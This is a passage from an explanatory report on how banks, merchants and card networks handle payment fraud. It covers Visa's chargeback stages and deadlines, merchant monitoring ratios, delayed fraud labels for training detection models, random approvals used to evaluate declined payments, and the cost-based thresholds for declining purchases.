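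| The $400 in the meantime | Back in her account after 10 business days if the investigation continues | She need not pay it |

Provisional credit is a refund that the bank can take back if it decides the claim was wrong. It matters more with a debit card, because the $400 has already left the customer's account and she may need it for rent, whereas with a credit card she has only received a bill.

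The bank's dispute analyst then decides whether to reclaim the money from the merchant's side through a chargeback. Visa sorts disputes into four categories: fraud, authorization problems, processing errors and consumer disputes. A charge for a phone the customer never ordered belongs under fraud. It would be a consumer dispute if she had ordered the phone and it never arrived, or a processing error if the shop had charged her twice.

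The choice of category determines whether anyone reads the merchant's evidence before the money moves. In fraud and authorization disputes, Visa's system assigns the loss automatically, without manual review, according to ChargebackStop, which helps merchants with disputes. An online shop that did not use 3-D Secure bears the loss, so the electronics shop loses both the $400 and the phone.

The shop can still object through its acquirer. The acquirer can start pre-arbitration, a last attempt to settle the dispute between the two banks, and send evidence such as the delivery record. An analyst at the issuer reads the evidence and accepts or rejects the objection. If the issuer rejects it, the acquirer can ask Visa to rule, which is called arbitration.

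Consumer disputes and processing errors go through one more round, because the merchant replies before pre-arbitration begins. The table gives each side's time limits. Visa (2016) published the 30-day and 10-day limits in a guide to its current dispute process. Chargeflow, a company that fights chargebacks for merchants, still lists the same limits in its *Visa Chargeback Dispute Rules, Fees & Time Limits (2026 Playbook)* (2026).

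| Stage | "I never ordered it" (fraud) | "It never arrived" (consumer dispute) |
|---|---|---|
| Cardholder disputes the purchase | Usually within 120 days | Usually within 120 days |
| Merchant replies to the chargeback | No separate stage | 30 days |
| Pre-arbitration begins | Merchant's side, 30 days | Issuer, 30 days |
| The other side answers | Issuer, 30 days | Merchant's side, 30 days |
| Request for arbitration | Merchant's side, 10 days | Issuer, 10 days |
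| Longest total after the chargeback, before a ruling | 70 days | 100 days |

A consumer dispute that takes this long runs past the 90 days a bank has under U.S. law to answer its customer. The bank may therefore have to make the refund final before it knows whether it can recover the money.

In practice, the merchant has less than 30 days because its bank needs part of that time to review the documents and pass them on, according to *Visa Chargeback Rules*, a guide from Chargebacks911, another dispute company. Mastercard gives merchants 45 days to respond, according to a comparison by SeamlessChex, a payment company.

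Visa also charges U.S. merchants more the longer they take to act on a dispute. Since April 2025, according to Chargebacks911's *Visa Rule Changes — April 2025*, a merchant that accepts a dispute within 10 days pays no fee, while one that takes 11 to 15 days pays 50 cents. If the merchant does nothing for 30 days, the dispute expires and the fee is $7, up from $1. These fees are small for a single dispute but add up for a shop with thousands.

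The dispute analysts can move the $400 back and forth until the last deadline passes, but they cannot recover the phone. A missed deadline usually ends the dispute, regardless of the evidence. Arbitration is rarely worthwhile for a purchase of this size because the network's fees can exceed the price of the phone.

### When the customer did buy the phone

Now suppose the customer ordered the phone herself and is lying. At first the bank's analyst sees the same claim. Any difference is in the merchant's evidence, which may show that the order came from the same device as her earlier purchases and that the courier delivered the phone to her home.

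In 2023 Visa changed its rules to give more weight to this kind of evidence in online fraud disputes. Under the new standard, Compelling Evidence 3.0, a merchant can match the disputed purchase with earlier ones that the customer did not dispute, using details such as the device, the internet address or the delivery address. When Visa announced the change, it forecast that the new standard could save small businesses more than $1 billion over five years.

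A match is strong evidence that the cardholder placed the order, but it isn't proof. A teenager who orders a phone on the family computer produces the same match as a parent who orders one and then denies it. The bank's analyst may find out about the teenager by calling the parent and reading out the order details. According to Chargebacks911, an issuer in Europe must certify that it has contacted the cardholder about the merchant's evidence before it takes the case to pre-arbitration.

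In the 2026 merchant survey, 83 percent of merchants said they used compelling evidence of some kind. The share using information about the item rose from 56 to 64 percent, while fewer used device details, IP addresses or account logins. This seems odd, because a device is better evidence of who bought the item than a product description, which establishes what the shop sold.

Merchants believed that false claims made up 17 percent of their fraud disputes, down from 20 percent a year earlier, yet 64 percent of merchants said false claims had increased. Both answers could be right if other fraud disputes grew faster, but they could also reflect the change in the mix of countries. These are the beliefs of merchants, who lose money when a claim succeeds, and nobody checked the individual cases.

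The merchants put the average cost of resolving one such dispute at $82. If a merchant could save the whole $82 by giving in, it would have to win at least 21 percent of disputes over a $400 phone to break even, and it would lose money disputing the $80 shoes even if it always won. Some of the $82 is probably unavoidable, so the break-even rate may be lower. A customer who lies about small purchases has a good chance of getting away with it, because investigating her can cost more than she took.

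Merchants blame the banks as well as the customers. Among those that reported more false claims, 29 percent said issuers made it too quick and easy to file a dispute, as did 81 percent among the Merchant Risk Council's members. Visa now gives U.S. issuers a reason to be more selective about filing disputes. According to Chargebacks911, an issuer whose ratio of disputes to sales exceeds 150 percent of the regional average pays $5 for each dispute above the threshold. To avoid the fee, a bank could investigate claims more carefully or refund small amounts from its own money.

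### Too many disputes

Visa processed a record 106 million disputes in 2025, 35 percent more than in 2019, according to The Paypers' *Visa launches six dispute resolution tools for issuers* (2026). But transactions on Visa's networks grew by 21 percent in the last two of those years alone, so disputes may well have grown more slowly than purchases.

Visa's networks processed about 2,400 transactions for every dispute in the 2025 financial year. If an analyst at the issuer spent half an hour on each dispute, the work would take about 29,000 full-time people worldwide. That is roughly 1 percent of the 2.8 million clerks needed to approve every purchase at one minute each. Merchants and acquirers would also need staff, but many disputes take far less than half an hour because rules settle them.

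To keep the number down, Visa monitors merchants and their acquirers. Its current program, the Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program, replaced five others, according to Digital Transactions' *A Year into VAMP, Visa Issues New Dispute Resolution Tools* (2026). Each month Visa calculates one ratio for card-not-present payments, which Visa (2025) defines in a fact sheet:

(fraud reports + disputes) / settled transactions

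In the United States, Canada, Europe and Asia-Pacific, Visa has considered a merchant's ratio of fraud reports and disputes to online payments excessive since April 2026 if it is at least 1.5 percent, down from 2.2 percent. An issuer can report a purchase as fraud and also dispute it, so one fraudulent purchase can count twice. A shop with 100,000 online payments in a month reaches this level with 1,500 reports and disputes, which could come from only 750 fraudulent purchases.

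In those regions, the merchant threshold applies only to merchants with at least 1,500 cases a month. Visa would therefore not count a shop with 20,000 monthly payments as excessive until its ratio reached 7.5 percent. Small merchants can have serious fraud problems without crossing the threshold on their own.

Their acquirers face stricter limits, which apply to all their merchants combined. Visa classifies an acquirer as "above standard" at 0.5 percent and "excessive" at 0.7 percent. *Update to the Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program (VAMP)*, a help page from the payment processor Checkout.com, lists fees of $4 per case for an above-standard acquirer and $8 per case for an excessive acquirer or merchant. The fees start after a grace period if the breach is the first within 12 months. The shop with 1,500 cases could owe $12,000 a month.

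A merchant can also incur the $8 fee at a ratio of only 0.5 percent if its acquirer is classified as excessive, so its costs depend partly on the acquirer's other customers. This gives acquirers a reason to watch their merchants closely and perhaps drop the worst ones.

Visa has a separate limit for card-testing attempts. A merchant is over the limit if Visa identifies at least 300,000 attempts in a month and they make up at least 20 percent of the merchant's authorization requests. Declined attempts count, so a merchant can be over the limit even if banks refuse every stolen card.

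If a merchant refunds the customer before a claim becomes a formal dispute, Visa leaves the dispute out of the program's ratio, although Checkout.com says any fraud report still counts. Visa also excludes fraud reports that meet the Compelling Evidence 3.0 standard. A merchant close to the limit therefore has a reason to refund even a claim it believes is false, unless its evidence meets that standard.

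### Writing rules for the next million purchases

An analyst who answers alerts affects one purchase at a time. An analyst who writes a rule affects every later purchase that fits it.

Suppose the bank's analyst notices five alerts in one morning for purchases under $2 at the same online flower shop. Flowers rarely cost that little, so thieves are probably testing stolen cards there. The analyst drafts a rule to decline online purchases under $2 at that shop and runs it against last month's transactions. The rule would have stopped 400 purchases, 380 of them fraudulent. Reviewing those 400 by hand, at ten minutes each, would have taken about 67 hours, and by then the thieves would have known which cards worked.

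The test also shows that the rule would have blocked purchases by twenty genuine customers. The analyst may accept this, or add a condition that exempts anyone who has bought from the shop before.

A mistaken rule takes effect just as quickly. If an analyst at the illustrative bank with 23 million purchases a year wrote a rule that wrongly declined 1 in 1,000, about 63 customers a day would have a good card refused until somebody noticed. A bank can reduce this risk by having a new rule only create alerts at first, or by giving it an end date. Rules without end dates accumulate. An attack on a flower shop may last a week, but the rule against it could keep refusing customers for years after everyone has forgotten why it exists.

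Other decisions involve policy more than fraud detection. Managers set the threshold for declining a purchase. They also decide whether analysts should block a card when the customer doesn't answer, and below what amount the bank should refund a claim without investigating. A model can estimate the consequences of each choice, but someone at the bank has to decide which mistakes are more acceptable.

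Network staff make policy in the same way. People at Visa decided that an online shop without 3-D Secure should usually bear the loss from fraud. Software then applied that decision to the $400 phone, regardless of whether the shop had been careless.

### Is software taking over the reviews too?

Raise, an online gift-card exchange, has almost stopped reviewing orders by hand, according to PYMNTS's *Raise Cuts Chargebacks 45% and Nearly Ends Manual Fraud Reviews* (2026). Its staff once reviewed as many as 18 percent of orders, which took more than 10,000 hours a year, or the work of five or six full-time people. They now review 0.25 percent. Over three years, the chargeback rate fell from 0.53 to 0.29 percent. The company's fraud-detection supplier, Sardine, adjusted its existing rules and built custom models.

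Gift cards are a hard test of fraud screening because thieves can resell them quickly and spend the money before the cardholder disputes the charge. If the reviewers had been catching a lot of fraud that the new system missed, chargebacks should have risen when the reviews stopped.

The evidence has gaps, however. "As many as 18 percent" is presumably a peak, so the fall from a normal month may be smaller. Raise had no comparison group, and other things may have changed in three years. The result also comes from a success story about a supplier's product. A system can reduce both reviews and chargebacks by declining more orders, including good ones, so lower rates alone do not show that customers are better off.

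In disputes, much of the automation so far consists of simple rules. Visa's Rapid Dispute Resolution lets a merchant decide in advance which claims to refund, for example all those under $50. The software then refunds those claims before they become chargebacks, and nobody has to judge whether they are true. *payabl. and Visa launch dispute resolution tool for merchants* (Albu, 2026) describes the tool, launched on the platform of payabl., a payment company serving UK and EU merchants, as a replacement for handling each case manually.

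Claims that require judgment still produce a lot of paperwork. When Visa announced six new or updated dispute tools in April 2026, Sam Abadir of the research firm IDC criticized institutions that still used "fragmented, manual processes", according to PYMNTS's *Visa Targets Fraud and Friction as Disputes Hit Record* (2026). His comment appeared in Visa's news release, so it is not independent evidence of how common such processes are.

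Visa designed some of the tools to help analysts rather than replace them. Visa says Dispute Doc Analyzer summarizes the merchant's documents for the issuer's analyst and extracts the key details. For acquirers, it can fill in the merchant's response forms. Dispute Intelligence gives the person handling the case advice based on predictions from Visa's global data. For merchants, Dispute Recovery Manager goes further, using generative AI to automate the challenge to a chargeback and estimate the chance that the challenge will succeed. It was still in a pilot when The Paypers described it, with an expansion planned for late 2026.

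These descriptions come from the seller and include no tests of whether analysts make better decisions. A useful test would compare the decisions and speed of analysts reviewing the same closed cases with and without the summaries. Time saved alone would be weak evidence, because analysts can also save time by not reading the documents.

Adoption is also a poor guide to a tool's quality. In the 2026 merchant survey, 53 percent of merchants said they used generative AI in fraud management. Only 32 percent of the Merchant Risk Council's members did, compared with 82 percent of other large merchants, yet the members reported less fraud and won twice the share of their disputes. The two groups may differ in many other ways, so this does not show that the tools make results worse.

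Issuers also plan to automate more. PYMNTS's *Nearly 9 in 10 Card Issuers Turn to AI to Stop Fraud* (2026) reports that 89 percent of issuers surveyed by the outlet's own research arm planned to adopt or expand at least one AI tool against fraud. Half named detection and scoring as the most important use of AI. Software already makes that decision, and a better score could reduce the number of alerts without changing how analysts review those that remain.

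In a dispute over the $400 phone, AI could soon write the shop's objection and summarize it for the bank. The customer might have used AI too, as some merchants already complain that buyers use it to misrepresent the goods they received. The bank's analyst would still have 30 days to answer. But if the summary left out that the parcel went to an address the customer had never used, the analyst would have to open the original documents to find out.

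## How does the system learn when the truth arrives late?

A bank learns whether a purchase was fraudulent in two ways. Its analysts check a small number of alerts, often within a day, and cardholders report any other fraud when they notice it. The bank could learn the truth about the $400 phone order the same afternoon if an analyst calls the customer, or three weeks later when she reads her statement. This wait for a label of fraudulent or genuine is called the label delay.

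Most purchases are labelled genuine because no one disputes them. *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2017) describes a working system that applies this label by default once a set time, such as a month, has passed without a dispute.

### How late the labels are

*The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) measured the time between the first fraud on a card and the card being blocked in a real fraud detection system. Only 1 percent of defrauded cards were blocked within an hour and 30 percent within a day. Most were blocked within a week to ten days. More than 90 percent of the accounts had another transaction within a day of the first fraud, so the next transaction usually arrives before the bank knows about the fraud.

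Companies on the merchant's side wait longer. *TRIDENT-Seq* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports the delays at Ant for payments made in April and May 2026.

| Days after the payment | Share of fraud reports and chargebacks received |
|---|---|
| 30 | 65.5% |
| 60 | 85.7% |
| 90 | 93.9% |
| 120 | 98.3% |

The shares leave out anything reported after October 26, so the true shares are probably a little lower. Ant's delays may be longer because a bank can block a card as soon as the customer calls, while Ant has to wait for the report or chargeback to reach it.

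### When the cardholder is wrong

Both kinds of label depend largely on the cardholder's word. Take the earlier example of a million purchases with 1,000 frauds. Suppose cardholders overlook 100 of the frauds and falsely deny making 150 genuine purchases. The bank's records then show 1,050 frauds, close to the true number, but 150 of those are genuine purchases, and the 100 overlooked frauds are recorded as genuine. A model trained on these records learns to treat some thieves' purchases as normal and some customers' ordinary purchases as fraud.

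If merchants are right that 17 percent of their fraud disputes are false claims, about one in six fraud labels from those disputes is wrong.

An analyst who phones the customer gets an answer sooner, but it can be wrong for the same reasons. The customer may have forgotten the purchase or may be lying. After an account takeover, the thief may answer the phone and confirm the order. A scam victim will also truthfully confirm a payment, because they made it themselves.

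Missing labels can also make a good detector look bad. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) describes a check of 20 accounts. All had been deactivated, and their case notes pointed to payment fraud. Many were banned in later fraud cases, so a test against the earlier list of known fraudsters would have counted correct warnings as false alarms.

### A hundred cards a day

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues studied how a bank should combine the few labels its analysts provide quickly with the many that arrive late. They used more than 75 million online purchases by European cardholders from 2013 to 2015, of which about 0.2 percent were fraudulent. The purchases had already been authorized, so the model chose which cards analysts should check, not which purchases to decline.

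The researchers assumed that analysts could check 100 cards a day and would label all the recent purchases on each. Labels for all other purchases arrived after seven days. Every day, the researchers trained two random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. They trained one on 15 days of analysts' labels and the other on eight days of late labels. They averaged the two models' fraud probabilities and sent the 100 riskiest cards to the analysts.

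The main measure was precision among the top alerts, the share of the 100 checked cards that had been used for fraud. It suits a team that has time to check only 100 cards, because the team would not reach fraud further down the list.

| Training data | Defrauded cards per 100 checked, 2013–14 | 2014–15 |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts' answers and late labels, in separate models | 35 | 37 |
| Analysts' answers only | 32 | 32 |
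| Correct labels for every purchase in the past week | 25 | 30 |
| Analysts' answers and late labels, mixed in one model | 22 | 25 |
| Late labels only | 21 | 25 |

Mixing the analysts' answers with the late labels wasted most of the analysts' work, because the late labels vastly outnumbered the answers. A model trained only on the analysts' answers did better than one trained on a complete set of correct labels for the past week, which no bank could have. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues explain that a model learns to rank suspicious cards best when it trains on other suspicious cards, and a complete set consists almost entirely of ordinary purchases.

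The order changed when the measure was how well each model ranked all purchases, not just the riskiest. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the model trained on complete labels scored 0.96 in the later data, and the model trained on the analysts' answers scored 0.87. An issuer has to score every purchase during authorization, so a model that is good at choosing alerts may be a poor choice for deciding which purchases to decline.

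The researchers also tried to correct the bias in the analysts' answers with a standard method that gives less weight to the kinds of purchase analysts check most often. This made the alerts worse, catching 25 or 26 defrauded cards instead of 32, because the purchases given less weight were the ones most likely to be fraud.

In a test with 30 days of analysts' answers and a longer delay of 15 days, the separate models found 38 defrauded cards per 100 in both periods. A model updated daily with late labels found 24. One never updated found 20 in the earlier period and 23 in the later one, so daily updates helped little without fresh answers from analysts.

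These numbers come from purchases made more than ten years ago, and the results varied a lot from day to day, partly because some days had more fraud to find. Later work has asked whether analysts should also check less suspicious cards that would help the model learn. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) kept the two models and tested ways of choosing such cards. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues had thought analysts would ignore these requests, since each one takes time away from a riskier card. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025), which deals with insurance claims, warns that a model can learn the wrong patterns of fraud if only the most suspicious cases are checked. It recommends choosing cases at random, with riskier ones more likely to be picked.

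### Purchases that never happened

Nobody can dispute a declined purchase, so the bank may never learn whether it was genuine. Its next model therefore has no examples of the purchases that the current model scores as riskiest. Suppose thieves order phones at night and the model declines almost all of their orders. The few night-time phone orders it approves are mostly genuine. A new model trained on approved purchases would learn that such orders are safe and would approve the thieves' orders.

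Something similar seems to have happened at Stripe. In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a talk published in 2018, Manapat described training a second model a year after the first, with the same method and the same amount of data. It performed much worse. He explained that the first model had been blocking payments all year, which changed the data available to train the second. Fraudsters also adapt, he said, but that was not the reason for such a large drop.

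His remedy was to approve a small random share of the payments the model would have blocked. Suppose the illustrative bank, with 23 million purchases a year, would normally decline 3,000 a month. It approves 5 percent of them at random and waits for the fraud reports. Each of these purchases then counts as 20, because the bank approved 1 in 20.

| | Fraudulent | Genuine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
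| Approved at random | 45 | 105 | 150 |
| Estimate for all 3,000 (× 20) | 900 | 2,100 | 3,000 |

The bank now knows that only about 30 percent of the purchases it wants to decline are fraudulent. If cardholders report another 1,000 among purchases with lower scores, the model is catching about 900 of 1,900 frauds, or 47 percent. When the bank trains its next model, it gives each of the 150 purchases a weight of 20 and all others a weight of 1.

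Because the estimate is based on only 150 purchases, chance alone could easily have put it anywhere from 23 to 37 percent. Six months of data would narrow the range to 27 to 33 percent, if fraud did not change during that time.

At $160 per fraud, the 45 frauds cost $7,200 a month. A bank can get more information per dollar by approving more purchases just above the threshold, where the model is least certain, and very few with the highest scores. The weights then vary, so an approved purchase that had a 1 in 5 chance of approval counts as 5 purchases, and one that had a 1 in 10,000 chance counts as 10,000. According to Manapat, Stripe's estimates jumped whenever a single payment with such a large weight entered or left the 90-day window.

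He also pointed out that a buyer who is declined often tries again. If each attempt had a separate 5 percent chance of being let through, a thief who tried ten times would succeed at least once about 40 percent of the time. The bank should therefore make one random choice for the whole checkout session. It is unclear whether Stripe still works this way.

The bank also has to consider who pays for the experiment. A cardholder whose debit card is used fraudulently may be without her money for up to ten business days, and she never agreed to take part. If the shop did not use 3-D Secure, it usually bears the loss. A fair version might include only small purchases, though the bank would then learn nothing about large ones. The bank could also cover every loss itself and refund customers at once. Declining everything also does harm, since in this example it turns away 2,100 genuine purchases a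 month.

Ant went further in the first stage of its trial and did not let the competing models block any payments for eight weeks. Han and colleagues wanted to learn the outcomes of payments that the models would otherwise have stopped, which meant letting some fraudulent payments through.

eBay has tried to learn from blocked payments without approving any. Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Stream LLM-Guided Reward Design for Reject-Inference-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model on 2.1 million approved payments and 3.9 million blocked ones. A language model wrote the formula that rewarded correct decisions during training. For approved payments, the formula used the actual outcome. For blocked ones, it relied mainly on the score from eBay's newest fraud model.

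In a test on payments from April to July 2026, each system was set to catch 80 percent of fraud by value. Of the money this method stopped, 55 percent was fraudulent, compared with 50 percent for the same method without the blocked payments and 47 percent for eBay's production score. But blocked payments have no outcomes, so the test presumably covers only payments that eBay approved. If the newest model wrongly rates some group of customers as too risky, this method could pass the mistake on, whereas approving some payments at random would reveal it.

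### How often to retrain

Thieves change their methods when a bank blocks them. If the bank declines purchases under $2 at the flower shop, thieves can test stolen cards with $3 purchases or move to another shop. Customers' habits change too. These changes, which researchers call drift, gradually make old training data less useful.

It is hard to say how quickly detection decays. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) tested a model over four successive periods without updating it. The model's F1 score, which combines the share of fraud caught with the share of alerts that are correct, fell from 0.27 to 0.20. Retrained models scored 6 to 10 percent higher than the old one but also declined. Fraud became rarer over the same periods, which tends to lower the F1 score even if a model is as good as before.

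With eBay's production score set to catch 80 percent of fraud, 61 percent of the money it stopped in April 2026 was fraudulent, but only 19 percent in May. Qu and colleagues attribute such swings to changes in the mix of fraud. A manager who compared only those two months might have replaced a model that had not gotten worse.

Retraining has to wait for the labels to arrive. In Manapat's example, Stripe left a gap of 60 days. If a bank does the same and replaces its model every three months, the newest purchases in the model's training data are two months old on its first day of use and five months old on its last. The bank could shorten the wait to 30 days, but if its fraud reports arrived as slowly as Ant's, about a third of the frauds would still be labeled genuine.

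*When to Retrain* (2026) adds that the old model keeps making decisions until the new one is in service, and that companies often retrain on a fixed schedule partly because there is little evidence for anything better. *ChequeMark* (2026), a study of fraud in check deposits, proposes retraining when a 30-day average of detection quality falls by more than 5 percent, and only after people at the bank approve. It also warns that frequent retraining can make a model worse. The proposal is untested, and judging by eBay's figures, a 5 percent threshold would probably set off many false alarms.

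Frequent retraining also makes the model harder for staff to follow. In a test on simulated purchases in *Class Weighting versus Amount Conditioning in Credit-Card Fraud Detection* (2026), the reasons behind the scores of fraudulent purchases shifted more with monthly retraining than with a fixed model (0.074 against 0.057, where 0 means no change). A new model can also give higher scores overall, so that an unchanged threshold of 90 declines more purchases than it did the day before.

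### How long a fault can go unnoticed

Suppose the illustrative bank normally approves 33 frauds a day and a faulty new model approves 50. If reports arrive as they do at Ant, cardholders will have reported about 33 of the first day's 50 frauds after 30 days. The bank normally sees 33 once all the reports are in, so anyone who forgot that more reports were due would miss the fault. By then the model would have let through about 510 extra frauds, worth roughly $82,000.

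The bank can correct for this by dividing the 33 reports by 0.655, the share that usually arrives within 30 days, to get the true figure of about 50. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) warns that such estimates fail if people start reporting fraud faster or more slowly. For example, a new app that alerts customers to every purchase could speed up reporting and make fraud appear to rise when it hadn't.

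However many old labels a bank has, they cannot show how many of today's approved purchases are fraudulent without some assumption about how fast fraud can change. Deng (2026) proves in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* that without such an assumption, the same evidence is consistent with none of those purchases being fraudulent or all of them. He suggests having analysts check a random sample of automated decisions and trusting the results less as they age.

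In his simulation with online purchases, Deng capped fraud at 2 percent of automatic approvals. If he assumed that the risk stayed constant, the evidence justified automating 84 percent of decisions. If he assumed that it could rise by 0.05 percentage points a day, the share fell to 5 percent, because the labels were often two weeks old. He sent the remaining purchases to analysts, which a bank cannot do while a customer waits at the till.

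A bank could still check approved purchases afterwards, but fraud is so rare that random checks take a lot of work to find it. In that simulation, checking 10 percent of decisions required the least human work overall. The illustrative bank would need 213 people to check that share at ten minutes each, as many as it would need to approve every purchase at one minute each. With two analysts, it could check about 63 purchases a day and would find about one fraud a month at the usual rate of 33 approved frauds a day.

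A model that declines too many genuine purchases is harder to detect from outcomes, because a declined customer has no charge to dispute. Unless the bank randomly approves some purchases the model would decline, it must rely on other signals to detect the problem. The times in this table are rough estimates.

| Signal | How soon it can change | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | Minutes | Whether the declined purchases were fraudulent |
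| Calls from customers | Hours | People who simply use another card |
| Analysts' findings on alerts | About a day | Fraud that raised no alert |
| Fraud reports from cardholders | Days to months | Genuine purchases that the bank declined |

Approval rates are most useful when calculated for small groups of purchases. The mistaken rule in the earlier example refused 63 good customers a day. Out of 63,000 daily purchases, that lowers the overall approval rate by only 0.1 percentage points, which nobody would notice. But if all 63 were buying from an airline that has 100 purchases a day, of which the bank usually approves 95, the airline's approval rate would fall to 32 percent, and staff could see the drop by midday. A Stripe guide uses a similar invented case, in which a team notices declines rising for one card brand over a few days and has to find out why.

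However, a falling approval rate is not enough to show whether the new model is refusing good customers or stopping an attack that the old one would have missed. Ant monitors approval rates and false declines during its trials and can return to an earlier model. A bank that switched back within the hour would protect its customers if the new model was at fault, but would let the thieves back in if there was an attack. Most of the fraud reports would then come days or weeks later.

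## What do wrong decisions cost, and who can contest them?

A bank's threshold for refusing purchases depends on how it weighs the money it could lose to fraud against the risk of losing customers whose genuine purchases it refuses. But the shop often pays for the fraud, and customers bear much of the harm from a false decline and get little explanation.

### Where to set the threshold

Let p be the probability that a purchase is fraudulent, L the loss from approving a fraud and C the cost of refusing a genuine purchase. Approving the purchase costs pL on average, and declining it costs (1 − p)C. The bank should therefore decline when

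pL > (1 − p)C

Adding pC to both sides gives p(C + L) > C, so the bank should decline when

p > C / (C + L)

Suppose approving a fraudulent purchase costs $100 (L) and declining a genuine one costs $10 (C). The bank then declines any purchase whose risk of fraud is above 10/110, or about 9 percent. At a 20 percent risk, approving costs $20 on average and declining costs $8, so the bank declines, even though four out of five such purchases are genuine. At a 5 percent risk, approving costs $5 on average and declining costs $9.50, so the bank approves.

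Höppner, Baesens and colleagues (2020), in *Instance-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Learning for Detecting Transfer Fraud*, derive a more general formula in which correct decisions can also cost money. They assume the bank has to contact the cardholder whenever it flags a purchase, even when the purchase is fraudulent. The cut-off is then the cost of the contact divided by the amount of the purchase. In their example, contacting the cardholder about a €1,000 purchase costs €10, so the cut-off is 1 percent. The purchase has a 10 percent chance of being fraudulent, so the bank should block it.

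Both formulas need an accurate probability of fraud, not just a score that ranks purchases by risk. Suppose a model gives a group of purchases a 5 percent chance of fraud, but 15 percent of them turn out to be fraudulent. A bank that declines purchases above 9 percent will approve this group when it should decline it.

L can also be larger than the purchase amount. *A Survey of Online Card Payment Fraud Detection using Data Mining-based Methods* (2020) warns that a bank that considers only the amount may miss the first frauds on a stolen card. If a thief tests a card with a $2 purchase and C is $10, the cut-off is 83 percent, and the bank will almost certainly approve. But if a successful test leads to another $200 of fraud, L is $202 and the cut-off is below 5 percent.

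### Who pays for a fraud

By law, cardholders should owe little for fraudulent charges. In the United States, Regulation Z limits their liability for unauthorized use of a credit card to $50. Under Regulation E, someone who loses a debit card can owe up to $50 if she tells the bank within two business days of noticing, and up to $500 if she takes longer. She can owe more if she doesn't report fraud on her statement within 60 days. Visa's and Mastercard's zero-liability policies usually spare cardholders even the $50 or $500. In the EU, the limit for a lost or stolen card is generally €50, unless the cardholder acted fraudulently or with gross negligence.

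Network rules divide the rest of the loss between the issuer and the merchant's side. When a thief uses a counterfeit copy of a chip card, the merchant's side generally pays if the terminal cannot read chips, and the issuer generally pays if it can. This liability shift took effect for most U.S. shops in October 2015 and gave them a reason to buy terminals that read chips. Online, the issuer usually pays if the shop used 3-D Secure to authenticate the buyer; otherwise the shop pays.

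The table applies the formula to the $400 phone order. We assume that the shop bought the phone for $350 and that the issuer spends $15 on handling the claim and replacing the card, regardless of who pays for the phone.

| Who decides | L | C | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer, if it pays for the phone | $415 | $10 | 2.4% |
| Issuer, if the shop pays | $15 | $10 | 40% |
| Shop, if it pays | $350 | $50 | 12.5% |

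Without 3-D Secure, the issuer put the fraud risk of the phone order at about 7 percent. It would have declined the order if it had to pay for the phone, but because the shop would pay, it had good reason to approve. If the shop made the same estimate, it had good reason to ship, because its profit on genuine orders would outweigh its losses on fraudulent ones. A seller who earns only $8 on a $400 gift card would have a cut-off of 2 percent and should refuse an order with the same risk.

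With 3-D Secure, the issuer pays for fraud, so it has a reason to request a code. If the buyer enters the correct code, fraud is less likely and the risk may fall below 2.4 percent, in which case the issuer can approve an order it would otherwise have declined.

Real issuers are probably more cautious than a 40 percent cut-off suggests, because customers who find fraud on their statements may blame the bank even when the shop pays, which raises L. Still, issuers now bear a much smaller share of fraud losses than they used to, judging from the Federal Reserve's *Regulation II (Debit Card Interchange Fees and Routing)*, a report on debit and prepaid cards issued by U.S. banks with more than $10 billion in assets.

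| Share of fraud losses | 2011 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Merchants | 38.3% | 49.9% |
| Issuers | 59.8% | 28.3% |
| Cardholders | Less than 1.8% | 21.8% |

If an issuer lost only its average share of a $100 fraud and C stayed at $10, its cut-off would have risen from 14 to 26 percent over this period.

*Visa, Mastercard Push Fraud Costs Onto Merchants*, a lobbying document from the Merchants Payments Coalition, blames the card networks for merchants' growing share of fraud losses. The Federal Reserve attributes the increase largely to the growth of card-not-present payments, for which merchants bore 65.1 percent of fraud losses in 2023. Merchants' share of losses on these payments had fallen slightly since 2011, which weakens the coalition's argument. But the networks wrote the rules that make merchants pay for most online fraud.

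The cardholders' share is surprisingly high, given the legal limits. Prepaid cards are part of the reason, since their holders bore 56.3 percent of the losses. But *New Data on Card-Present and Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States* (Hayashi 2026) leaves out prepaid cards and still finds that cardholders' losses grew faster than their spending. Some cardholders may have missed the fraud, reported it too late or failed to convince their bank.

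The European Banking Authority and the ECB, the euro area's central bank, report that European customers bore 38 percent of losses from card payment fraud in 2024. The share was as low as 12 percent in some countries and above 87 percent in others. Customers bore around 85 percent of losses from credit transfer fraud. The two institutions suggest that differences in liability rules and in how easily customers can get their money back may help explain the gap between cards and credit transfers.

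### What a refusal costs

The cost of refusing a genuine purchase is harder to measure because it depends on what the customer does next. If she pays with another bank's card, the shop still makes the sale and the issuer loses only its fee. *Solving the "false positives" problem in fraud prediction* (2017) assumes that half of wrongly refused purchases do not go through on the same card and the issuer loses a 1.75 percent fee on each of those. Refusing a genuine $100 purchase then costs the issuer about 88 cents on average.

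Wrongly declining a payment costs the bank much more if the customer leaves. If a customer is worth $100 in future profit and one wrong decline in ten makes the customer leave, the average cost per wrong decline, C, is about $10. The consultancy Javelin Strategy & Research reports that 39 percent of wrongly declined cardholders said they had abandoned the card, which would make C about $39.

For a $100 fraud that the issuer pays for, these three estimates give cut-offs of 0.9, 9 and 28 percent. A more accurate model does not remove this uncertainty. *SecureBank* (2025), a proposed security design for banks, assumes for its experiment that a missed fraud is 50 times as costly as a false alarm, which is equivalent to a cut-off of about 2 percent. The ratio is not presented as an estimate of what banks lose.

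PaymentsJournal's *Using Artificial Intelligence, Visa Is Combatting Fraud* (2019) claims that 51 percent of cardholders used another card after a false decline. The article attributes the figure to "a study" but does not give the study's name, sample or sponsor, or say whether anyone checked that the declined purchases were genuine.

The trade publication Retail Dive describes a survey with a different result. After an online decline, nearly half of shoppers said they called the card issuer, 14 percent stopped shopping there and 10 percent went to another shop. That leaves fewer than a third who tried another card or payment method. The question covered declines for any reason, and some who called the issuer may have used another card afterwards.

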